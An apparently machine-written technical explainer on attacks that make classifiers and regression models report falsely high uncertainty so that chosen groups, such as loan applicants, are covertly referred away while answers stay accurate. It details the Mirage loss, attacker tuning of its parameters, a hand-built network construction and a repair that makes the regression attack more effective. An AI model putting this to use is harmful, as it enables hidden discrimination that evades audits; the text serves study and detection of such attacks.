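# Deliberately inflated uncertainty in predictive models: how it is done and how it can be detected

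## What does it mean to inflate a model's uncertainty, and who would gain from it?

A predictive model can report how confident it is in each answer. Banks, hospitals and other institutions can use that confidence level to decide when to rely on the answer. When confidence is low, the system withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person or asks for more information. Researchers call this abstention, and it is normally a safety measure. Someone who deliberately inflates a model's uncertainty exploits abstention by making the model report less confidence than is justified in cases they choose, while leaving its answers correct.

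*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to keep certain applicants away. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender arranges for its model to report low confidence about them. It then labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a convoluted review or asks for burdensome paperwork until they give up. Because the lender never refuses these applicants, the regulator sees fewer rejections, and the lender can present every referral as caution.

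The story assumes that the regulator counts refusals and pays less attention to referrals. A regulator who compared referral rates across groups would quickly see the disparity. But the disparity would not prove that the lender had inflated the uncertainty, because a model's real uncertainty can also be higher for one group, for instance when it was trained on few past customers from that group. The false uncertainty gives the lender an excuse that sounds technical and is hard for outsiders to check.

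### The terms, with numbers

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a model assigns a probability to each possible outcome. These probabilities make up its predictive distribution, and the highest of them is its confidence. If the model gives 0.92 to repayment and 0.08 to default, its confidence is 0.92.

A model that predicts a quantity usually gives a central value and a predictive variance, which measures the spread around that value. For example, a model might predict a hospital stay of 10 days with a variance of 1 (a standard deviation of one day). If the distribution is bell-shaped, about 95 per cent of the probability lies between 8 and 12 days. If the variance is raised to 9, that range widens to between 4 and 16 days. The predicted stay is still 10 days, but the prediction is much less useful to a ward manager.

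Rabanser and colleagues measure a classifier's uncertainty as one minus its confidence, and their system abstains when uncertainty reaches an abstention threshold that the user picks. The applicant above has an uncertainty of 0.08 and gets an answer if the threshold is 0.30. At the same threshold, an applicant with a confidence of 0.60 has an uncertainty of 0.40 and goes to review.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the rate at which it is correct. If the model was correct for 80% of all the applicants to whom it assigned a confidence of 0.80, it is calibrated at that level. If it was correct for 95% of them, it is underconfident by 0.15, and if it was correct for only 65%, it is overconfident by 0.15.

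### Where honest doubt comes from

A well-calibrated model will still be unsure about some cases. One reason is noise in the outcomes, which causes what statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Two applicants with identical files can fare differently because one later loses a job, and collecting more files with the same fields will not remove that uncertainty. The other reason is scarce data, which causes epistemic uncertainty. A lender with 50,000 files on salaried workers and a dozen on beekeepers knows little about how beekeepers repay, and more files on beekeepers would reduce that uncertainty.

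The line between them is less firm than the names suggest. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the features it receives. If the lender adds a question about job security to its form, its model can learn some of what looked like noise.

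Both kinds of uncertainty are good reasons to abstain. Rabanser and colleagues list three legitimate grounds: the case is unlike the training data, it lies in a thinly populated tail, or even the best possible classifier would often be wrong on cases like it. The first two are shortages of data and the third is noise. Inflated uncertainty comes from neither, but the applicant and the case officer cannot tell from a confidence of 0.60 alone whether the files are noisy, the files are few, or the lender trained the model to produce that number.

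### What the attack has to achieve

An attack of this kind must make the model report enough uncertainty to trigger abstention on a chosen set of inputs, called the uncertainty region. The model's answers must also stay accurate everywhere, including inside that region.

The attacker can define the region by a rule or by a set of examples. In one experiment on loan data, Rabanser and colleagues chose applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2 per cent of the test cases. The model has to behave normally outside the region, or the system would refer too many people to be useful.

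The lender still needs accurate predictions, both to know who would repay and to pass audits that compare predictions with outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues' attack, Mirage, uses a training penalty that pulls the probabilities inside the region towards an even spread but keeps the correct answer slightly more probable than the others. On the loan data, the model's accuracy in the region was 93.61 per cent before the attack and 93.73 per cent after it.

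The surplus is essential, because when the researchers removed it, accuracy inside the region fell to 51.34 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. An accuracy audit can easily detect this cruder version, as the researchers say, but only if the auditor checks the region itself. The region is so small that accuracy over the whole test set fell only from 91.71 to 90.96 per cent.

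A model that meets both requirements is underconfident almost by definition. Suppose the altered model gives each of 100 applicants in the region a confidence of 0.60. A calibrated model would be right about 60 of them, but this one is right about 94, because the lender needed to keep it accurate. The lender cannot close that gap of 0.34 without either raising the confidence, which would let the applicants escape review, or lowering the accuracy, which an ordinary audit could detect. The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts quantities. If its variance is too large and its central values are good, outcomes will fall inside its stated ranges more often than they should.

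The argument holds only if the model was accurate in the region to begin with. If the lender's model had been right about only 60 per cent of these applicants, a confidence of 0.60 would have been correct, and the lender could have sent them all to review without tampering.

### Three attackers

The lender controls the training procedure, which is the strongest position to attack from. It chooses the region to target, changes the training objective and tunes how much to lower the model's confidence. This gives it a covert way to deny service. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that healthcare providers and government agencies could use the same method to withhold treatment or benefits. When the lender drives away applicants whom its own model correctly expects to repay, it loses good customers, so its motive must be something other than credit risk. Rabanser and colleagues have discrimination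 in mind. An owner could also skip the training and report a false confidence with a correct answer, so their proposed audit includes a cryptographic proof that the reported numbers came from the model.

A different attacker controls only the training data. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) studies one who deletes or duplicates a few records before an honest analyst fits a Bayesian model. The analyst then bases a decision on the model's posterior, the distribution over its parameters given the data. In a simulated regression, the attack raised the posterior variance of one coefficient more than tenfold while keeping its mean close to the original. Because the inflated uncertainty concerns a general relationship rather than one person's case, it usually does harm through a policy or a rule.

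Their soil example shows who might gain from inflated uncertainty. A regulator uses a survey of 152 sites along the river Meuse to test whether frequently flooded land contains more zinc. A positive finding could justify limits on building there, so property developers would prefer an inconclusive one. On the full data, the estimated effect is 0.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability) from 0.18 to 0.66. After the attacker deletes 20 sites, the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.30. Because it now includes zero, the regulator has largely lost the case for restrictions.

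This example illustrates the motive for inflating uncertainty, but it involves little inflation. The estimate fell to 0.05, while the interval's width grew only from 0.48 to 0.51, so nearly all of the effect came from moving the estimate. Inflation alone could achieve the same end. If the variance of that coefficient grew tenfold around an unchanged estimate of 0.42, and the interval kept its shape, it would stretch from about −0.34 to 1.18. The regulator would have the correct estimate but no firm ground to act on it. These figures were calculated from the published interval; the experiment on the Meuse data had a different target.

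The attacker with the least access cannot change the model or its training data, only the inputs the model receives in use, for instance by slightly altering the pixels of a scan. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, define an underconfidence attack as a search for the small change, within a fixed size limit, that most raises the reported uncertainty. They class it as a threat to availability, meaning that people can no longer use the system. In their example, a doctor who relies on reported uncertainty to decide which tumour outlines to check ends up checking outlines that were fine. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) extends this concern to a hospital's whole processing pipeline.

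Inflated uncertainty can sharply increase the work of reviewing referred cases. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans a day and refers 5 per cent of them to a specialist, who spends five minutes on each. That is about four hours of work a day. If an attacker pushes the referral rate to 25 per cent, the reviews take almost 21 hours. This benefits anyone who wants to slow the service down or wants staff to stop heeding its warnings.

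Experimental evidence for this third attacker is limited. Ledda and colleagues formulated the underconfidence attack but tested its opposite, which makes a model look too certain. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an earlier attack that is closer to the scenario. It lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones without changing any predicted class, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal it. Only the lowered confidence in correct answers counts as inflated uncertainty, and the attack is designed more to scramble the ranking of cases by reliability than to flood a review desk.

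These positions overlap in practice. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2023), whose work Rabanser and colleagues summarise, showed that outsiders can force a system to fall back on human reviewers either by poisoning the training data or by planting triggers in the inputs. Someone who wants to exhaust the reviewers could use either method.

### How this differs from ordinary poisoning

Attackers who tamper with training data usually want wrong answers. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) demonstrates this with data from a real trial of small business loans in Mexico that covered 16,560 businesses. On the true data, the estimated effect of the loans on profit is −4.71 and the credible interval slightly crosses zero, which gives a government no reason to expand the scheme. The researchers then made 20 deletions and duplications,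 affecting about 0.12 per cent of the data. The estimate rose to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, which would probably lead a policymaker to expand the scheme.

Here the attacker has planted a false conclusion, and anyone who repeats the trial or recovers the original records can show that it is false. Backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger in the input makes a model give a wrong and often highly confident answer, leave similar evidence once somebody finds the trigger. Inflation leaves much less evidence because the falsehood is in the model's confidence. If the rejected loan applicants borrow elsewhere and repay, they confirm what the lender's model predicted. One applicant's outcome cannot expose the false confidence, because a person with a 60 per cent chance of repaying and a person with a 94 per cent chance will both probably repay. Detecting the difference requires many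 cases, with the confidence recorded for each.

The tools are much the same, though. Carreau and colleagues name manipulating posterior uncertainty as a notable use of their method, and Naveiro and colleagues did this with the same deletions and duplications.

### Has anyone done it?

The research that established the threat documents no real case. Rabanser and colleagues call their lender hypothetical and demonstrate Mirage on synthetic and public datasets. Naveiro and colleagues describe their property developers as a stylised attacker, and the overloaded doctor in Ledda and colleagues' paper is also a scenario. These are technical papers, not surveys of incidents, so the absence of real cases in them is weak evidence about what institutions have done. A successful attack would also be hard to notice, because its victims would just be asked for more documents.

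A convincing case would need evidence of the tampering itself, such as training code that singles out a group, records missing from a dataset in a pattern that benefits someone, or altered inputs. A disputed loan refusal is not enough, and neither is a long queue for manual review, which can also result from genuine uncertainty, sparse data or too few reviewers.

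## How can training lower a classifier's confidence without changing its answers?

The standard loss for training a classifier, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class on each training case. If an applicant repaid, the loss is 0.51 when the lender's model gave repayment a probability of 0.60, and 0.05 when it gave 0.95. Training reduces the average loss, so confidence rises towards 1 wherever the labels are predictable. To lower confidence for chosen applicants, the lender has to use a different loss for them and keep cross-entropy for everybody else.

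Mirage lowers a classifier's confidence without changing its answers by using a different training loss inside the uncertainty region. There, the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target that the attacker has fixed in advance. Elsewhere, the loss remains cross-entropy.

### The loss inside the region

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions p and q over the same classes:

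KL(p‖q) = Σ p(class) × log[p(class) / q(class)]

The sum runs over all classes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ. In Mirage, p is the model's output and q is the target.

With C classes, the target gives these probabilities:

- true class: ε + (1 − ε)/C
- every other class: (1 − ε)/C

The attacker sets the target probabilities for training by giving a share ε, called the bias parameter, to the true class and dividing the rest evenly among all C classes, including the true one. The true class therefore leads every other class by ε, which keeps the model's answer the same. At ε = 0 the target is uniform, and at ε = 1 all the probability is on the true class.

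For the lender's yes-or-no question with ε = 0.20, the target confidence is 0.20 + 0.80/2 = 0.60, and the other outcome gets 0.40. For an image classifier with 20 classes and ε = 0.15, the target is 0.15 + 0.85/20 = 0.1925, and each of the other 19 classes gets 0.0425. In their discussion of results, Rabanser and colleagues put the centre of the lowered confidences at 1/C + ε, where C is the number of classes. That formula gives 0.20 for the image classifier, which is close to the target, but 0.70 for the lender, which is 0.10 too high.

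The corresponding uncertainties are 0.40 and 0.8075, so a system with an abstention threshold of 0.30 would withhold both predictions. In general, the target uncertainty is (1 − ε)(1 − 1/C). With two classes, it can't exceed 0.50, and a lender facing a threshold of 0.30 can use any ε up to 0.40. If the threshold were 0.45, ε could be at most 0.10.

### Why the answers survive

The target depends on the true class, which the lender knows for its training cases but not for new applicants. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the model still gets new cases right. Suppose that a share r of the applicants with a certain kind of file repay. Averaged over those applicants, the Mirage loss is smallest when

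log-odds of repayment in the model = (2r − 1) × log-odds of the true class in the target

With ε = 0.20, a group in which 94 per cent repay gets a repayment probability of 0.59. A group in which 30 per cent repay gets 0.46, so the model predicts default with a confidence of 0.54. All the probabilities lie between 0.40 and 0.60, but the more likely outcome still has the higher probability in both groups. The most likely outcome also keeps the highest probability when there are more classes, and for any ε above zero. When ε is zero, the target is the same for people who repay and people who default, so the model cannot learn from the loss to tell them apart. This explains the near-random accuracy of the version without the surplus.

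The calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum, but real training only gets near it. With two classes and a target of 0.60, the penalty is 0.33 if the model gives the true class 0.95, 0.02 at 0.50, and only 0.08 at 0.40, where the answer has flipped. The loss therefore penalizes high confidence much more heavily than slightly favoring the wrong class. The answers are preserved only if the outputs stay close to the target, since a downward drift of more than 0.10 reverses the answer in this example. For an attacker, Rabanser and colleagues recommend the smallest ε that causes no misclassifications, and they found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

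### Tuning the attack

The general form of the loss multiplies the loss inside the region by a weight λ, between 0 and 1, and the loss outside by 1 − λ. A high λ lowers confidence more but may reduce accuracy in the region, while a low one may leave confidence too high to trigger abstention. The weight probably matters most for small regions. In the loan data, the region holds 2.16 per cent of the cases, or about one targeted case for every 45 ordinary ones. Setting λ to 0.5 weights every case equally, so the ordinary cases have far more total influence. The two groups would have equal total influence at a λ of about 0.98.

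An even spread can also look odd, as when a skin classifier gives the same probability to melanoma, acne and frostbite. A split between melanoma and a harmless mole would be more believable. Rabanser and colleagues describe a variant that spreads the uncertainty over a set of plausible classes, always including the true one. If three of 20 classes are plausible and ε is 0.15, the target confidence is 0.15 + 0.85/3 = 0.43. The pattern looks more natural, but confidence falls less than it would with an even spread.

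This variant cannot be used for training as written, because its target gives the implausible classes a probability of exactly zero. A standard classifier gives every class a positive probability, so the KL divergence, taken in Mirage's direction, is infinite. Giving those classes a tiny positive probability in the target would fix the problem.

Another variant divides the added uncertainty unevenly, giving more to the classes that most resemble the true one. Its formula gives the true class a probability of only ε and divides the remaining 1 − ε among the other classes, which can change the answer. If ε = 0.15 and one similar class gets half of the remainder, that class has a probability of 0.425, compared with 0.15 for the true class. With two classes, ε must be above 0.50 for the true class to remain the most probable. An attacker who wanted to use this variant without changing the answers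 would have to check that ε is larger than the probability given to any wrong class.

### Writing the doubt directly into the network

Training is the practical method, but Rabanser and colleagues also prove that someone can build false uncertainty into a network by hand. Their lemma applies to any feed-forward neural network (one in which signals pass through the layers in a single direction) and a box in the input space. A box sets lower and upper limits on each of some chosen features, for example an age between 18 and 35 and a credit score between 300 and 600. They prove that a second network exists that behaves identically outside the box and, inside it, adds a fixed non-negative amount to each class's raw score.

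The proof builds the second network from ordinary neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative:

1. Five neurons form a detector for the lower limit of a feature. Its output is zero below the limit, then rises to a small ceiling and stays there.
2. Five more form a detector for the upper limit, which is on below the limit and off above it.
3. An eleventh neuron adds the two signals and subtracts almost twice the ceiling, so its output is positive only when both detectors are on.
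4. Further neurons carry this signal unchanged to the end of the network, where the final connections scale it to the desired shift for each class.

A box with limits on several features needs one such set for each of those features. The written proof contains little detail on how to combine the sets, but another neuron of the kind in step 3 could do it.

In the lemma, the shift changes abruptly at the edge of the box. A network of this type cannot do this exactly because its output changes continuously, so there has to be a thin border where the shift is only partial. The builder can, however, make that border narrower than the gap between any two real records.

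The network turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change. To lower confidence, the network has to raise the logits of the wrong classes relative to the logit of the correct class.

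If the logit for repayment is 2.75 and the logit for default is 0, the classifier's confidence in repayment is 0.94. Adding 2.34 to the default logit lowers that confidence to 0.60, while adding 2.34 to both logits leaves it unchanged. Adding more than 2.75 to the default logit alone changes the answer to default.

The construction is clumsy as an attack because it applies the same shift to everyone in the box. An applicant whose repayment probability was 0.82 would drop to 0.30, so the model would now predict default. If the model already predicted default with a confidence of 0.88, the shift would raise that confidence to 0.99. To prevent this, the builder would have to divide the region into many smaller boxes, each with its own shift, and Rabanser and colleagues say that finer control takes more neurons. Mirage avoids this work because training finds a suitable adjustment for each case.

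The lemma matters more for auditing than for attacking. The audit proposed by Rabanser and colleagues uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that keeps the model hidden. It shows only that the reported numbers came from that model, so it does not help if the model's parameters produce the false doubt. The altered network's correct output is 0.60, and a proof of correct inference would therefore succeed.

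A proof that also covered training could rule out hand-built parameters, but Rabanser and colleagues consider existing methods infeasible for all but simple models. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) describes such proofs as a long-term safeguard because they would certify the exact loss and the whole course of training. An auditor would still have to judge whether the company had a good reason to use that loss.

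### The five experiments

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on one synthetic and four public datasets. For each, they first trained a model with cross-entropy on all the data. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. Finally, they fine-tuned the model with the Mirage loss, so the model could already classify the targeted cases well when the attack began.

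The synthetic dataset is a Gaussian mixture with three clouds of points on a plane, two with 1,000 points each and one with 100. The classifier is a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. The region is a rectangle inside one of the large clouds.

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which fall into 20 broader groups. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a common type of image network, to classify each photograph by its broader group, but with low confidence on willows, one of five kinds of tree in the collection. The model learned to recognise willows from examples rather than from a rule, so the low confidence had to extend to willow pictures it had not seen.

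For UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, a larger ResNet-50 sorted people into 12 ten-year age groups, and the region was white men. The other two datasets, Credit and Adult, are tables of personal records, and the models for both were shallow networks. Credit is the loan data, and Adult is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

The target confidences in the table follow from the formula above. The other figures are from Rabanser and colleagues.

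| Dataset | Uncertainty region | Share of data | ε | Target confidence | Overall accuracy, before → after | Accuracy in region, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Rectangle in one class | 5.31% | 0.15 | 0.43 | 97.62% → 97.58% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Willows | 1.00% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 83.98% → 83.92% | 91.98% → 92.15% |
| UTKFace | White men | 22.92% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 56.91% → 56.98% | 61.68% → 61.75% |
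| Credit | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.16% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 91.71% → 91.78% | 93.61% → 93.73% |
| Adult | Married, in a professional specialty job | 8.39% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 85.02% → 84.93% | 76.32% → 76.25% |

Every accuracy figure changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Confidence in the region fell in every experiment, and the lowered values clustered around the level that ε sets.

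The Gaussian region contains only about 22 of the 420 evaluation points, so a perfect score there is weak evidence. The samples of willows and targeted loan applicants are also small, at about 100 and fewer than 200. The evidence is stronger for Adult and UTKFace, where accuracy also held steady across roughly 800 and 1,100 cases. Equal accuracy does not prove that every answer stayed the same, because some could have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right. Few answers could have changed this way on Credit, since the model was right about 94 per cent of the region both times. On UTKFace, where it was wrong about 38 per cent, many could have changed without affecting the total.

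The researchers also lowered confidence in other regions: orchids and mushrooms in CIFAR-100; all women and all Asian people in UTKFace; people with a bachelor's degree in private-sector jobs and husbands with more than 13 years of education in Adult; and loans above $20,000 and loans with an interest rate below 6 per cent in Credit. The method evidently doesn't depend on one lucky choice of group. All the tests used neural networks, though, and the researchers leave other kinds of model to future work.

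### How cleanly the attack separates people

The lender needs an abstention threshold that catches the targeted applicants and few others, so Rabanser and colleagues measured how much the confidences inside and outside the region overlap. The overlap ranges from 0, when the two groups share no confidence values, to 1, when their distributions are the same.

| Dataset | Overlap at the ε used above | Overlap at ε = 0.50 | Overlap at ε = 0.80 |
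|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| UTKFace | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Credit | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Adult | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The overlap grows with ε on every dataset, because a higher ε puts the target nearer to the confidence of ordinary cases. On Credit, ε = 0.50 gives a target of 0.75, which would pass an abstention threshold of 0.30. A lender that chose this value to avoid detection would therefore lose most of the referrals it wanted. But a low ε leaves a wider gap between confidence and accuracy, which is easier to detect with a calibration check.

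UTKFace has the steepest rise, probably because people's ages are hard to guess from photographs. The unaltered model was right only 57 per cent of the time, so low confidence was justified for many faces outside the region as well. At ε = 0.80 the target confidence is 0.82, which is higher than that accuracy would justify, so the training could raise confidence for many of the targeted faces instead of lowering it.

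When Rabanser and colleagues removed every targeted case from the data used for checking, the altered models still looked slightly underconfident. They think this is because neural networks' outputs vary smoothly, so cases just outside the targeted region lose some confidence too. A 36-year-old with a credit score of 605 might therefore end up in the review queue even though the lender never targeted her.

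### The same mathematics in honest use

Every part of the Mirage loss was already in legitimate use. The target comes from label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces a fully certain label with a mixture of that label and an even spread across the C classes. If α is the weight on the even spread, the true class gets 1 − α + α/C, which is Mirage's target with α = 1 − ε. In a two-class problem with α = 0.1, the target for the true class is 0.95 instead of 1. Developers use label smoothing to reduce overfitting and improve accuracy. Unlike Mirage, they apply it to every training case. Label smoothing also takes the KL divergence in the opposite order, with the target first, but both versions are minimized when the model's output matches the target, provided the model can reach it.

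Label smoothing can impair abstention even when the developer has no intent to mislead. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image models from scratch and varied only the amount of smoothing. The more smoothing they used, the worse the models were at separating their correct answers from their errors. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed models could accept almost no images when the threshold was set to keep errors among accepted cases down to 1 per cent.

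Xia and colleagues propose that the damage occurs because smoothing holds down the highest logit more when the model is probably right than when it is probably wrong, which makes mistakes look relatively confident. Rescaling the logits after training largely repaired the damage. A company that followed a popular training recipe could therefore deploy a system that refers nearly everyone to a human reviewer, without intending to keep anybody out. It would be hard to target one group this way, though, because the smoothing applies to all cases alike.

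Mirage takes the order of the two distributions in its KL divergence from another technique, the confidence penalty. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) derives the penalty by reversing the divergence in label smoothing, so that the model's output comes first and an even spread of probability second. According to the derivation in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020), this penalty is the same, up to a constant, as rewarding the model for high entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Mirage uses a target other than the even spread, a possibility that the 2017 paper mentions but leaves to future work.

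Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) had already treated two sets of inputs differently in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, to make classifiers unsure about inputs unlike their training data. They fine-tuned each model with cross-entropy on familiar inputs and added a term that pushed its output towards equal probabilities for all classes on a large, varied set of unfamiliar ones. They chose the weight on this term so that it hardly affected accuracy, much as a Mirage attacker would.

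The extra training made the classifier safer by reducing false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects in ten classes, with the alarm set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images. The alarm also went off for 34.9 per cent of familiar images before the extra training and 9.5 per cent afterwards. Low confidence is justified for the unfamiliar images because they belong to none of the ten classes, so the method needs no ε to preserve a correct answer.

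The method most similar to Mirage makes a model unsure about certain people in order to protect them. *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who posts a photograph of a harmless birthmark, which an upload error distorts. A health insurer collects the picture and runs it through a public skin-cancer model, which confidently reports melanoma, and the person loses coverage. To prevent this, the researchers retrain the model before release so that it assigns equal probability to every class for the protected pictures. Hiding the model's output would not help, because the insurer has its own copy of the model.

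Ashiq and colleagues use a loss that is a weighted sum of cross-entropy on the ordinary cases and the KL divergence from the model's output to an even spread on the protected ones. This is Mirage's weighted loss with ε = 0. On a dataset of house numbers, it reduced the gap between the model's confidence and that of an even spread by more than a factor of three on the protected images, while test accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points. They also report that similar images outside the protected set kept their high confidence and accuracy, a precision that would be just as useful to an attacker.

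An investigator who found such a loss in a company's code could not infer a motive from its form, but the cases it was applied to would reveal more. Outlier exposure lowers confidence on inputs that have no right answer, and the privacy method lowers it on pictures that could hurt the person concerned. Mirage lowers it for people whom the model already classifies well, and deliberately keeps the right answer ranked first.

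A surplus for the true class that applies only to one group would be suspicious, because the company would be preserving answers that it plans to withhold. But a lender might have an innocent reason to smooth one group's labels, such as a belief that the group's repayment records contain many errors. The investigator could test that claim by checking a sample of those records.

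## How can a regression model be made to report high variance in one region?

A regression model usually reports its prediction and its variance as separate outputs, so an attacker can raise the variance without changing the prediction. This requires a loss that affects only the variance. A classifier's answer and confidence come from the same probabilities, so Mirage has to keep the true class more probable than any other to preserve the answer. Uncertainty in a yes-or-no question also cannot exceed 0.50, while a regression model's variance has no such limit.

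### How an honest model learns its variance

The usual model of this kind is a neural network that takes an input x and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Together they describe a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution over the outcome y. Developers train the network by minimizing the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is

½ × [(y − μ)² / σ² + log σ²]

The first term penalizes errors, but less so when the variance is high. The second term penalizes high variance. Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of 10 days and the patient leaves after 12, so the squared error is 4. The loss is 2.00 for a reported variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4, and 1.32 for a variance of 9. Over many similar patients, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so exaggerating the variance increases the loss.

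*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) describes how a user could decide when to abstain using this variance. If the loss from a prediction is its squared error and the loss from abstaining is fixed, the best policy is to issue the prediction only when the variance is no higher than the loss from abstaining. In one of the paper's case studies, a wind farm operator bids in the next day's electricity market only when the forecast of its output is certain enough. A forecaster who inflated the variance on chosen days could keep the operator out of the market without forecasting the wrong output. The mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy in regression, would not change, because it does not depend on the predicted variance.

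### The penalty on the logarithm

Rabanser and colleagues extend Mirage to regression in an appendix. Outside the uncertainty region, the loss remains the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Inside, they replace it with

λ × (log σ² − log σ²_target)²

The attacker picks the target variance, and λ is a positive weight. The penalty is zero when the reported variance equals the target and grows as the reported variance rises above or falls below it.

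The researchers don't explain why they use the logarithm, but it makes the penalty depend on the ratio between the two variances instead of the difference. With a target of 4, a variance of 0.0625 is 64 times too small and a variance of 8 is twice too large. Penalties based on the squared difference would be about equal, at 15.5 and 16. With the squared difference of the logarithms, they are 17.3 and 0.48, so training concentrates on the cases where the model is still far too certain.

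The ratio also doesn't depend on the units. If the hospital measures stays in hours instead of days, every variance grows by a factor of 576, but the logarithmic penalty stays the same. A penalty on the plain difference would grow by a factor of more than 300,000, and the attacker would have to tune λ again. Finally, the logarithm of a variance can be any number, so training can move it freely in both directions, while the variance itself must stay positive.

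### One synthetic experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested the penalty on artificial data with a single input. The true curve is a sine wave plus a quadratic:

f(x) = sin(2x) + 0.3x² − 0.4x + 1

They added Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varies with x:

σ(x) = 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−(x/1.5)²)

The noise is greatest at x = 0, where its standard deviation is 1, and falls towards 0.2 on either side. The researchers trained one model honestly and another with the altered loss, using a target variance of 4 for x between −3 and −2.

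This part of the curve is easy to predict. At x = −2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.25, but the target standard deviation is 2, eight times as large. The true value there is 4.83, so a range of two standard deviations either side would run from about 4.3 to 5.3 for a well-calibrated model and from 0.8 to 8.8 for one that met the target. The target is also twice the standard deviation at the noisiest point on the curve, so an abstention threshold set at a variance of 2 would withhold predictions in this region and almost nowhere else.

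The researchers report that the honest model estimated its uncertainty correctly and that the attacked model showed much higher variance in the region. Their evidence is one figure comparing the two models' curves and ranges. They give no error for the predicted mean, no results from repeated runs and no test on real data, so the evidence for the regression attack is much weaker than for the classifier attack.

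### A gap in the formula

In the classifier attack, the loss inside the region still depends on the true class, but the regression penalty contains neither the outcome y nor the predicted mean μ. If the attacker uses the objective as Rabanser and colleagues print it, training does not use the outcomes recorded in the region, and the model can predict any mean there without increasing the loss.

The predicted mean might still be accurate inside the region, because the network has to produce a continuous curve and learns the correct values just outside. But if the curve were a straight line between the correct values at −3 and −2, the prediction at x = −2.5 would be 4.47, which is too low by about one and a half standard deviations of the noise. The inflated range would easily cover that error, so a user would have little reason to suspect it.

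An attacker could start from a model that has already learned the whole curve, as the researchers did for their classifiers. The mean would be accurate at first, but nothing in the formula would keep it accurate. The mean and variance outputs often share most of the network, so training that raises the variance can also shift the mean.

In the description of the experiment, the model is "additionally penalized" inside the region, which suggests that the researchers may have kept the likelihood there and added the penalty to it. In the printed objective, however, the penalty replaces the likelihood. Only the version that keeps the likelihood secures the accuracy that the attack is supposed to preserve.

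### Keeping the likelihood

The simplest repair is to train on the sum of the likelihood loss and the penalty inside the region. Since μ appears only in the likelihood, the best mean is still the true one. The variance becomes a compromise between the true noise and the target. If the mean is accurate and the noise has variance v, the combined loss is smallest when

log(σ²_target / σ²) = (1 − v/σ²) / (4λ)

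This equation is not in the paper, but it follows from setting the derivative with respect to log σ² to zero. It has exactly one solution for each λ. At x = −2.5, where v is about 0.062, the solutions are:

| λ | Reported variance | Reported standard deviation | Multiple of the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest training) | 0.062 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
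| 1 | 3.13 | 1.77 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.90 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

With λ = 0.1, the attack would largely fail even though the reported variance is seven times too high. An honest model reports more than 0.46 for every input between about −1.1 and 1.1, because the noise there is that large. Any threshold low enough to withhold the prediction at x = −2.5 would also withhold all of those. With λ = 1, the variance is well above anything an honest model would report on this curve. An attacker who wanted a variance of exactly 4 could raise λ, or keep it at 1 and set the target at about 5.1.

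In the printed version, nothing inside the region counteracts the penalty, so a sufficiently flexible network would reach a variance of 4 there for any positive λ. The value of λ would matter only because the region shares parts of the network with other inputs.

Another repair is to translate the classifier's loss directly. The target would be a Gaussian centred on the true outcome, with the variance that the attacker wants, and the loss would be the KL divergence from the model's Gaussian to that target:

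½ × [σ²/σ²_target + (y − μ)²/σ²_target − 1 − log(σ²/σ²_target)]

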